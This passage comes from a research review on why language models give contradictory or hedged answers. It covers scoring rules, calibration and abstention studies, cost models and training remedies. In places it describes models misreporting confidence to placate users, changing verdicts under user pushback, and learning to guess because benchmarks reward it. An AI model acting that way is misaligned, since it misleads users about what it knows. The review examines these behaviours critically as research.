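| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving 0.7 to both a claim and its negation loses 0.58 whichever is true, while giving 0.5 to both loses only 0.50. The second report therefore dominates the first, meaning that it scores better in every case, so the first is an avoidable error. Giving 1 to the claim and 0 to its negation may be overconfident, but no report dominates it, because it scores perfectly if the claim is true.

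The same holds for any two probabilities a and b that don't add up to 1. Let e be the excess, a + b − 1, and subtract half of it from each. If the claim is true, the new loss is

(1 − a + e/2)² + (b − e/2)² = (1 − a)² + b² − e²/2

The loss falls by e²/2 if the claim is true and, by symmetry, by the same amount if it is false. When both probabilities are 0.7, e is 0.4 and the loss falls by 0.08.

*Dominating countably many forecasts*, a 2014 paper, traces this idea to Bruno de Finetti, who gave two definitions of coherent forecasts in 1974. The first requires that no set of bets at the forecaster's prices guarantee a loss. The second requires that no rival set of forecasts have a lower Brier score in every case. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a dominance result to argue, without appealing to bets, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability for the sake of accuracy.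 *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves a more general version, in which some coherent forecast scores better than any given incoherent one whatever happens, and no coherent forecast has such a rival.

According to Pruss (2021), *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, the standard version of the theorem assumes a finite number of possible outcomes and a continuous, strictly proper scoring rule that adds up the losses on each statement. Later work dropped the requirement to add up losses, and Pruss replaced continuity with a weaker condition.

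Applying the theorem to B also requires turning its sentences into probabilities. If both halves are flat assertions, B gives probability 1 to the landing and 1 to its denial, and is certain to lose 1. But a generous reader might take B as a clumsy way of saying "I'm about 50% sure", which is coherent, and the theorem doesn't determine which reading is right. Applying the theorem also requires scoring both statements. If a calibration test scores only the claim, a model whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time could pass even if it also gives 70% to the denials.

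### Goldstein's argument that models must be incoherent

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a program that predicts the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities. Suppose that X and Y can't both happen, and that a model divides its probability between three views about how likely they are:

| View | Weight | X | Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
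| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it follows the first view on X and Y, giving 30% and 40%, which together imply 70% for "X or Y". But the second and third views both give 30% for "X or Y" and have a combined weight of 0.6, so the model answers 30%.

A bookmaker could exploit this. The model would pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if X happens and $40 for a similar bet on Y, then sell a $100 bet on "X or Y" for $30. The payouts cancel out, so the model loses $40 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Changing the three forecasts to 16.7%, 26.7% and 43.3% would reduce the total Brier score, where lower is better, by about 0.05 in every case.

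A person with the same doubts could avoid the problem by averaging the three views, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein points out that choosing the most likely answer differs from averaging. Sampling is worse, because the model may then give different answers to the same question.

The argument doesn't explain blends, because it applies to answers given in separate conversations. Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model from being coherent within one conversation, since it can take its earlier answers into account. When a model writes the second half of B, the first half is already in its context.

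Goldstein also assumes that the model assigns probabilities to words consistently across related questions, and that it is uncertain which percentage to state. He defends the second assumption by pointing out that training text is varied and training discourages extreme predictions. This defense seems weaker for models trained further with rewards. If the reward were the Brier score, the best numbers to state would be the three averages. Training might not reach those averages exactly, because 20% and 21% for X earn almost the same reward, but the remaining incoherence could be small.

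A model might also have coherent internal probabilities that its answers don't reflect. Goldstein replies that such states wouldn't count as beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce coherent actions. That reply is more relevant to whether models have minds than to whether their answers contradict each other. Goldstein leaves open how often the incoherence occurs in practice.

### A test for uncertainty and conflict

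A model may hedge because it is uncertain about the facts or because its objectives conflict. Dhingra distinguishes factual accuracy from usefulness to the user, fair representation and safety, and notes that one question can involve several of these. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, a model needs to give consistent advice about drugs and doses to be accurate and safe, but a range of treatments to be useful. That tension would remain even if the model knew every relevant fact.

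A model that is certain about the Moon landing might say it "probably" happened, to avoid annoying a user who thinks NASA faked it. This reply is coherent, so a contradiction detector wouldn't flag it, but it misstates the model's confidence. Conversely, an ordinary mistake such as a miscount can produce a contradiction.

To tell the two causes of hedging apart, researchers could vary one thing at a time:

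| What changes | If hedging reflects uncertainty | If hedging reflects a reward conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Questions get harder | More hedging | Little change |
| The topic gets more sensitive, with accuracy unchanged | Little change | More hedging |
| The user has a different opinion but offers no evidence | Little change | Hedging follows the user's opinion |
| The grader rewards caution more | Same stated confidence, though the model may decline more often | Lower stated confidence |

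A model that declines to answer when mistakes are penalized more heavily may still be honest, because its probability of being right hasn't changed. If it changes its stated probability to please the grader, it is misreporting its uncertainty. Changing that probability in response to a user's opinion can be legitimate, though, because the opinion can be evidence, for example if the user is an expert. A model can also hedge both because it is uncertain and because its objectives conflict, so a test for telling the two apart would show how much each contributes.

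### What recent data show

Models hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But hedging was a poor guide to individual answers, because three quarters of the wrong ones had no hedge. Wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

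The same study included questions that omitted necessary information, such as who or what they referred to. A model has to guess the missing part to answer such a question, and 52.0% of these answers were wrong. Yet the models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% versus 22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information first.

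Pham and Tran found a stronger relationship when models did express their confidence. They used systems that gave separate answers from a supplied text and from the model's own knowledge, and grouped the second kind by the hedge the model wrote:

| Wording | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
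| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the wording became less certain, as it should if hedges reflect uncertainty. But Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers, and Llama used none in 29%.

Other data suggest that the audience affects how models discuss probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research by Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Neither severity nor anxiety necessarily makes the model less certain of the facts. But leaving out an explanation isn't the same as changing a hedge, and a model might reasonably speak differently to an anxious person.

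*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how easily nine frontier models changed their verdicts on questions such as whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. Repeating the question, adding random characters or reversing the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted pushback changed 25% to 71%, and persuasion attempts by another model changed 62% to 91%. Even mild expressions of doubt changed 10% to 45%, depending on the task.

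A user's mild doubt contains little evidence, so changing a verdict in response looks more like deference than a reasonable response to uncertainty. The changes mostly made verdicts less accurate, but random changes would do the same if most of the original verdicts were right. Uncertainty also played a part, since the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would change was how much a group of models disagreed before any pushback. The researchers had also chosen items on which judges were likely to be unsure, and they measured reversals, not hedges or blends.

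These results suggest that both uncertainty and the audience affect what models say. None of the studies varied accuracy and audience separately while counting hedges, so they don't show how much ordinary hedging comes from each.

### When a scoring rule makes it worth answering

Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that models optimised for such tests learn to guess.

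They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

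| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | Expected score, t = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A model that is 70% sure should answer when the confidence threshold is 50% and decline when it is 75%. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model only has to make the right decision at each threshold, without stating a probability.

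If the grader marks any answer containing a falsehood as wrong, B always receives the full penalty, so "I don't know" scores better at every threshold above zero. A grader that only checks for the correct statement would mark B correct whichever side was true, as with the earlier rubrics that a contradictory answer can exploit.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

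In another test, each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the question stated a penalty of 1 point. So whether the more cautious system looked better or worse depended on the scoring rule. Like entropy, this method could miss a model that gave B both times.

### Whether models follow the threshold

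A model can decline more often without using the threshold. Dongsun Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

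Without the line, the higher threshold reduced abstentions by 5.5 points. On average, the models also made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of the questions that no fixed belief about the answer could justify, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt told them the probability that their answer was right, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. These results make the wording of the prompt a third possible cause of hedging. If an experiment changed the grader's instructions and the available replies together, researchers could mistake the effect of wording for a reward conflict.

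Larger models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B's confidence predicted when it would abstain. Without a stated threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. When given a threshold, it responded to both the threshold and its confidence but underweighted its confidence. A one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

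### Confidence after further training

The first stage of training encourages calibration, because the penalty for each token, −log p, is itself a proper scoring rule. If an answer is right 70% of the time, the best probability to give it is 0.7. A reward for accuracy has a different optimum. If the model gives the likelier of two answers with probability q, its expected accuracy is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

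which is highest when q is 1. With a KL penalty, a β of 0.1 and a reference policy that starts at 70%, the earlier formula for the best policy gives the likelier answer a probability of about 99%. The model would look overconfident if someone read that probability as its confidence, although it would know no less than before.

There is some evidence of this pattern. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. In Dongsun Moon's models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, a later stage that trains on comparisons between answers, while accuracy hardly changed. Adjusting the probabilities with a single setting for each model removed most of the difference in calibration,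 which suggests that the training had made the probabilities more extreme without destroying the information in them.

When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, though, the same models usually gave a number close to the maximum. In one experiment, the researcher trained OLMo 3 7B to state better-calibrated percentages. Two of the three trained versions then gave 29% for about 99% of their answers. This brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy, but a user can't tell a good answer from a bad one if both come with the same 29%. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 14 different values after training. Both experiments used supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

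*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning changes when a model's confidence is useful, rather than simply making it less useful. On mathematics problems, confidence after reinforcement learning was the most reliable signal for choosing between several completed attempts, while confidence after supervised fine-tuning was the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early. After reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. The paper measured confidence during reasoning, and a model could have a useful internal signal without choosing words like "probably" to match it.

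## Whether a blend is worse than a clean choice

A blend is always partly false, but someone who notices the contradiction may check the facts before acting. A clean answer that is wrong has no contradiction to prompt that check. So a blend could sometimes do less harm than a clean choice, depending on how hard the facts are to check and how harmful a mistake would be.

### The cost of checking and the cost of being wrong

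Suppose a clean answer is right with probability p, the user acts on it without checking, and acting on a wrong answer costs L. The expected cost is (1 − p) · L. If the user gets a blend instead and notices the contradiction, checking costs c. Assume for now that the check always finds the right answer. The blend is then better when

c < (1 − p) · L

If p is 0.9 and L is 100 minutes, the blend is better when checking takes less than 10 minutes. The same calculation works in dollars.

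| Chance that the clean answer is right | Cost of a mistake | Blend is better if checking costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 |

The relevant p is the model's accuracy on the questions where it would otherwise blend, which could be much lower than its overall accuracy. If a model is right 99% of the time overall but only 60% on those questions, the limit for L = 100 is 40 instead of 1. When the conflict comes from a reward for agreeing with the user, p depends on which reward has more influence, even if the model can answer correctly.

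Checks can also fail. If a check finds the right answer with probability v, the blend costs c + (1 − v) · L, and is better when

c < (v − p) · L

With v at 0.95, the limit in the main example falls from 10 to 5. If the user's other sources are less reliable than the model, v is below p and the blend is worse even when checking takes no effort.

### When the user misses the contradiction

Some users won't notice the contradiction and will act on whichever half they prefer. Let m be the share of users who do this, and h the chance that their preferred half is right. The blend's expected cost, again with perfect checks, is

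(1 − m) · c + m · (1 − h) · L

The table uses p = 0.9, L = 100 and c = 4, so the clean answer costs 10.

| Share who miss the contradiction | Preferred half right 90% of the time | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 17.8 | 32.8 |

If the preferred half is right 50% of the time, the blend becomes worse than the clean answer once about 13% of users miss the contradiction, or about 6% if that half is always wrong. In the first column, the blend stays better however many users miss the contradiction, because those who do are no worse off than with the clean answer.

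The last column is the most relevant to the Moon example. A user who thinks NASA faked the landings could read B as agreement, and a user who thinks they were real could read it as confirmation. A clean A would at least tell both users the truth, although the first might reject it. The model doesn't include that possibility because it assumes everyone acts on a clean answer.

### What people did with contradictory answers

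In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants were right more often, 30.3% of the time instead of 16.7%.

Most of this gap probably reflects how persuasive the consistent explanations were. When the AI system gave a wrong answer with no explanation, participants were right about 27% of the time, which is close to the figure for contradictory explanations. The comparison is rough because only three questions had contradictory explanations.

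The results also give little support to the idea that a contradiction makes people check the answer. Participants did not spend significantly more or less time on a question, or open sources significantly more or less often, when the explanation was contradictory than when it was consistent or missing. Those who noticed a contradiction may have just switched to the other answer, which is easy when there are only two.

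When the AI system was wrong, participants who checked the sources provided did better but still usually gave the wrong answer. Their accuracy was 37.0% when they opened at least one source and 24.2% when they opened none, although the sources were mostly accurate. Across all questions, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. If opening a source caused the whole difference in accuracy, the extra minute would be worthwhile whenever avoiding a mistake was worth more than about eight minutes. But participants chose whether to open the sources, so some of the difference may come from who did so and on which questions. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

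The experiment was also unusually favourable to contradictions, because none of the explanations for correct answers contained one. A blend can also open with the right answer, as B does, and the contradiction might then lead people to reject that answer. If a contradiction reduced agreement with right answers by the same 13.6 percentage points observed for wrong ones, it would lower users' overall accuracy by about 11 points on two-option questions where the model is right 90% of the time.

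Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Those who noticed signs of unreliability, such as contradictions, examined the replies more thoroughly. But these participants opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the main experiment, so people may be more careful when they are being watched.

A bad compromise is harder to recognise when the question is moral. In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Ryan SangBaek Kim (2026) gave three families of language models 60 dilemmas, such as whether to protect someone's privacy when disclosure might prevent harm. Coherent replies usually acknowledged both values and explained the trade-off. Replies that Kim classed as "collapsed" more often switched between incompatible commitments, gave generic safety advice, or offered reassurance without addressing the conflict.

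Three trained raters judged whether each of 1,500 replies had collapsed. Each pair agreed on about 57% of the replies, and kappa was between 0.04 and 0.05, barely better than chance. This suggests that ordinary users can't be relied on to recognise when a reply to a moral dilemma has gone wrong. The figures don't measure how often people miss a contradiction, because "collapsed" covers much more than contradiction.

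### A qualified answer can give the same warning

A model could also give a qualified answer instead of a blend or a clean choice. For the triangle problem, it could write: "The algebra gives 24, although I also associate this problem with the answer 48. You can check by putting 24 back into the equation." This gives the user the same reason for caution as a contradiction would, but also explains the conflict and how to settle it.

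Checking should therefore cost less than it does after a blend. Call the lower cost k. A user who knows roughly how likely the answer is to be right can also skip the check when a mistake wouldn't matter much. If reading the qualification costs r, the expected cost of a qualified answer is

r + the smaller of k and (1 − p) · L

The table below uses invented penalties, with c = 4 for checking after a blend, k = 3 and r = 0.2. It assumes that every user notices the contradiction in the blend, which is the best case for blending.

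| Chance of being right | Cost of a mistake | Clean answer | Blend | Qualified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 4 | **3.2** |
| 0.9 | 20 | **2** | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.999 | 100 | **0.1** | 4 | 0.3 |

The qualified answer is better than the blend in every row. In general, it is better whenever r + k is less than c, meaning that reading the explanation and checking takes less effort than puzzling over the contradiction and checking. This resembles the earlier result that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast always has a better Brier score. But here the result depends on r, k and c, and a very long or confusing qualification could be worse than a blend.

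The clean answer is best in the last two rows because the doubt isn't worth the reader's time. This is usually true of the Moon landing, where a caveat would add almost nothing. In the first row, where a check is worthwhile, the clean answer is the worst of the three. That a blend beats a clean choice in such a case is therefore a weak argument for blending, unless the model can't produce a good qualified answer.

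Some evidence suggests that qualifications change what people do. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier experiments found that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people judge when to rely on an AI system, and others don't. In one of these experiments, published in 2024 as *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, several of the same researchers showed 404 participants answers to medical questions from a fictitious AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as the one in the title, reduced participants' agreement with the system and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

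Partial answers can also be coherent. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025), 480 participants evaluated replies to potentially harmful requests. Replies that gave general information but left out actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The study measured what participants thought of the replies, not whether they helped participants make better decisions.

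None of these experiments randomly gave people a clean, a qualified or a blended answer to the same question, so the ranking in the table comes from the model and its assumed costs.

### When the middle option is the worst

If an answer tells someone what to do, a compromise between two good instructions can be worse than either. Suppose a car is heading towards an obstacle and could avoid it by steering 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right. The average of the two is to drive straight into the obstacle. This is mode-averaging again, but without any uncertainty about which side is correct, because both are safe.

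Mixing the steps of two procedures can fail in the same way. An administrator can back up a database by shutting it down and copying its files, or by leaving it running and using an export tool. A blend of the two could be to copy the files while the database is running. The files may change during the copying, which can make the backup unusable. Each step makes sense in its own procedure, so the administrator might not discover the problem until the backup is needed.

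In both cases either clean choice would work, so even picking one at random would be better than the compromise. The harm from a blended instruction also depends on when the user notices the contradiction. A user who notices it before starting might lose a few minutes, but discovering it halfway through a procedure could be as harmful as getting a wrong answer.

### The miners puzzle

A well-known puzzle in moral philosophy gives the opposite result. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners. Blocking the wrong one sends all the water to the miners, and all ten drown. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

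Donald Regan described a version of the case in 1980, and Derek Parfit later made it widely known. These are the expected numbers of survivors:

| Chance that the miners are in the first shaft | Block the first | Block the second | Block neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | **9** |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | **9** |
| 95% | **9.5** | 0.5 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft is best unless the rescuers are more than 90% sure where the miners are. The earlier formula gives the same threshold. One miner is certain to die if the rescuers block neither shaft, so c is 1, and ten die if they block the wrong one, so L is 10. Blocking neither is better when 1 < (1 − p) · 10, which means p is below 0.9.

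Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane used the puzzle in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) to question an argument that seems valid. If the miners are in the first shaft, the rescuers should block the first shaft. If the miners are in the second, the rescuers should block the second. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers should block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept the premises but reject the conclusion. They argue that what people should do depends on the information they have, and that ordinary rules for reasoning with "if" can fail for this kind of "should".

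This matters for blends because blocking neither is the right decision even though, wherever the miners turn out to be, another option would have saved all ten. It is right because its result is nearly as good as the best in either case. Similarly, B is false whichever side is right, but that alone doesn't make giving it a bad decision, which also depends on what happens to the person who reads it.

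But the puzzle doesn't support contradictory answers, because "Block neither shaft" is a coherent instruction. The rescuers can carry it out, and a model could recommend it with a reason: "We don't know where the miners are, and blocking neither shaft saves nine of them either way." A blend of the two clean choices would be more like "Put all the sandbags at the first shaft, and put them all at the second." The rescuers couldn't follow that and would lose time working out what it meant.

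A compromise can be good only if the situation has a good middle option. The rescuers have one because they can leave both shafts open. The Moon question has no halfway answer, though someone who is unsure can suspend judgement or investigate further.

### The case for a clean choice

People can use a clean answer directly. A yes-or-no column in a spreadsheet can store A or D, but someone has to interpret B first. A program that reads only the first word of B would record "Yes", and one that reads the last clause might record "No". In such a system nobody sees the contradiction, so it can't work as a warning.

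A clean answer is also easier to check and to hold someone responsible for. Answer A makes one claim, and anyone who finds it false can record an error. Over many answers, these records give an accuracy rate that users and developers can act on. With answer B, a company accused of misleading its users can point to whichever half turns out to be right.

These advantages are smaller when nobody checks the answer. A clean falsehood is easy to use, so it is dangerous when a mistake would do serious harm. The case for committing to one side is therefore strongest when the model is very likely to be right, a mistake would do little harm, or either option would work, as with the obstacle.

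### The case for a visible contradiction

A contradiction can reveal a conflict that a one-sided answer would hide. In the triangle example, the model could have written a false derivation that led to 48. That reply would be consistent, and a reader would have to redo the algebra to find the mistake. The model instead derived 24 and then gave 48, so the reader only has to compare two lines. Since models often don't disclose a conflict, a clean answer by itself isn't good evidence that there was none.

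The contradiction may be even more useful to developers than to the person who receives it. One user's confusing answer could lead a developer to a wrong label in the training data, and correcting that label could prevent many later errors. This is also a reason to be careful about simply penalising contradictions in training. The penalty could make a model answer 48 consistently, which would remove the contradiction without correcting the error.

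However, developers can find conflicts without showing users contradictory answers. They can look for them in a model's reasoning, in tests or in several samples of the same answer, while users get a qualified answer that discloses the conflict. The argument therefore supports preferring a visible contradiction to a hidden falsehood, but it gives little reason to prefer one to open disclosure.

### What developers ask of their models

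Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidelines that discourage evasive answers. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is Anthropic's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where it exists, but not to give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people. Claude can also openly decline to answer without being vague.

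These norms apply most directly to an evasive reply such as "The Moon landing remains a widely discussed event." Both halves of B are definite, but one is false. A qualified answer is compatible with the norms if its doubts are real, but adding "probably" to "the landing happened" just to avoid annoying the user would violate them.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines, the *Model Spec*, called for "straightforward, unambiguous answers" to questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, for example, the model should say yes and not call it a complex question. But on most moral questions, OpenAI wanted the model to present the relevant context without taking a side.

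Three other parts of that version are close to the problem of blending:

- A developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. OpenAI preferred a reply that briefly mentions the restriction and then gives the distance in kilometres. It considered a reply with only the kilometres misleading, and a flat refusal unhelpful.
- A user asks for the volume of a bomb they say they want to build. OpenAI counted it as a violation if the model refuses to help with a bomb but then calculates the volume of a sphere of the same size. The objection was that the model still helps, not that the reply is inconsistent.
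- When a request is unclear, OpenAI wanted the model to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. This is the same trade-off as in the cost model, with a question to the user in place of a check.

OpenAI has since revised the guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include the premise that the Moon landings were faked. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the guidelines around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. This value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

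In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. He says a model that gets an ambiguous request should now cover every likely meaning if possible, and ask for clarification as needed. If the meanings call for incompatible answers, covering them all is coherent only if the model says which answer goes with which meaning. Mowshowitz also notes that the five values often conflict, and criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them a poor guide to hard cases.

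Published norms describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models may not always follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow OpenAI's guidelines, and write that the company is still working to bring its systems closer to them. The guidelines cover everything from risky situations to style, so a model's overall score would not show how often it gives vague or contradictory answers.

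## Ways to get a coherent resolution

Developers can address a conflict by changing the reward, the way they combine objectives, the behaviour they train for, or the prompt. Some narrower fixes have already come up. Correcting a wrong label removes one source of conflict, adding ordinary training examples can make a fine-tuned model more consistent across samples, and resampling reduces the errors caused by combining policies word by word.

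### Penalising contradictions

The most direct remedy is to subtract points for contradictions. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called PatternRL. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to detect the four faults in PatternEval from an answer's text. During reinforcement learning, this detector checked a random 60% of answers. The reward dropped by 0.02 each for contradiction and performative reasoning, and by 0.05 each for leaked working and repetition, up to a total of 0.1. Wrong answers already scored zero, so the penalties affected only correct ones.

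The researchers applied the method to two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, and compared it with training on correctness alone. All the figures are for answers written without thinking:

| Model and training | Any fault | Contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 44.22% | 12.96% | 45.71% |
| 4B, correctness only | 51.55% | 13.83% | 48.05% |
| 4B, PatternRL | 38.47% | 11.01% | 47.30% |
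| 8B, original | 36.77% | 9.65% | 49.37% |
| 8B, correctness only | 44.33% | 9.91% | 50.57% |
| 8B, PatternRL | 29.98% | 10.85% | 50.71% |

Compared with correctness-only training, PatternRL reduced the share of answers with any fault by 13.08 percentage points in the smaller model and 14.35 in the larger one. About half of each reduction reversed an increase that correctness-only training had caused. Accuracy hardly changed on this benchmark, but on ten others it fell by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one.

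PatternRL had a much weaker effect on contradictions, which fell by 2.8 points in the 4B model but rose by 0.9 points in the 8B model. The rise is about 23 answers out of 2,415, and the researchers report a single training run, so it could be chance. PatternRL also nearly halved leaked working in the 8B model, which may have exposed contradictions that the judge would otherwise have counted only as leaked working.

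The size of the penalty may be part of the problem. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt. If all eight are correct and one loses 0.02 for a contradiction, that answer's advantage is −2.47, so training pushes strongly against it. But if one of the other seven is wrong and scores zero, the contradictory answer's advantage becomes +0.30, compared with +0.36 for the correct answers without a contradiction. Training then reinforces the contradictory answer almost as much as the others. A larger penalty would help, but only about 60% of the detector's contradiction flags agreed with human labels, so it would also penalize coherent answers flagged by mistake.

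PatternRL also leaves open what happens when two rewards favour opposite answers, because its main reward was for correctness alone.

### Constraints and priorities

Developers can also change how they combine the objectives. A fixed weighted sum can make the blend score highest, as in the earlier examples. With a hard constraint, developers set a minimum for one reward and maximise the other. The earlier scores for accuracy and agreement were (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for D and (0.7, 0.7) for B. If every answer must score at least 0.9 for accuracy, only A qualifies.

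The result is different if the minimum applies to the average, as it usually does in constrained reinforcement learning. A model could then give A two thirds of the time and B one third, for an average accuracy of 0.9 and an average agreement of 0.23. Giving A nine tenths of the time and D one tenth would also average 0.9 for accuracy, but only 0.1 for agreement. So the best policy under this constraint gives the blended answer, B, a third of the time. If B earned only 0.3 from each reward, the best policy would instead give D, which denies the landing, a tenth of the time.

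Training usually enforces such a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises when the average is below the minimum and falls when it is above. This is in effect a weighted sum with a weight that changes during training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained methods as often unstable and hard to optimise.

A strict priority rule compares answers on accuracy first and uses agreement with the user only to break ties. The more accurate answer wins, however strongly the user agrees with another. The drawback is that this holds even when the difference in accuracy is tiny. If the accuracy scores are noisy, exact ties will almost never occur, so agreement will rarely affect the choice.

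The right priority can also depend on the situation. Accuracy should come first when someone asks whether the Moon landing happened, but not when they ask for a short story in which NASA faked it. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) represents a model's priorities in each context as a graph, with an arrow from one value to another if the model favours the first when forced to choose. If the arrows form a loop, the graph gives no overall ranking, and developers would need another rule.

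Constraints and priority rules both need a separate score for each objective. Some evidence suggests that separate scores are better anyway. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently come close to the performance of models trained on only one.

### Adjustable weights

Instead of settling on one compromise, developers can let users choose the weights. Some methods put the weights in the prompt. Another, called MODPO, trains a separate model for each of several weights, using comparisons between answers. Its ideal policy at each weight is the one that the earlier formula gives for a weighted sum of rewards. With the usual reference policy (A at 50%, D at 45% and B at 5%), β at 0.1 and b at 0.7, the Moon answers would be:

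| Weight on accuracy | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 20.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.5 | 37.9% | 28.0% | 34.1% |
| 0.6 | 71.8% | 19.5% | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 96.2% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Moving the weight between the objectives away from the middle makes compromise answers rarer, but a user who chooses 0.2 gets an answer that is coherent but false. Adjustable weights make more sense for length or tone, where people can reasonably want different things.

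They are also unnecessary when one model can satisfy both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can predict this before training. Their first measure is the conflict rate, the share of answer pairs on which the two objectives prefer different answers. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on answers from the starting model. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and trained models at five or six weights:

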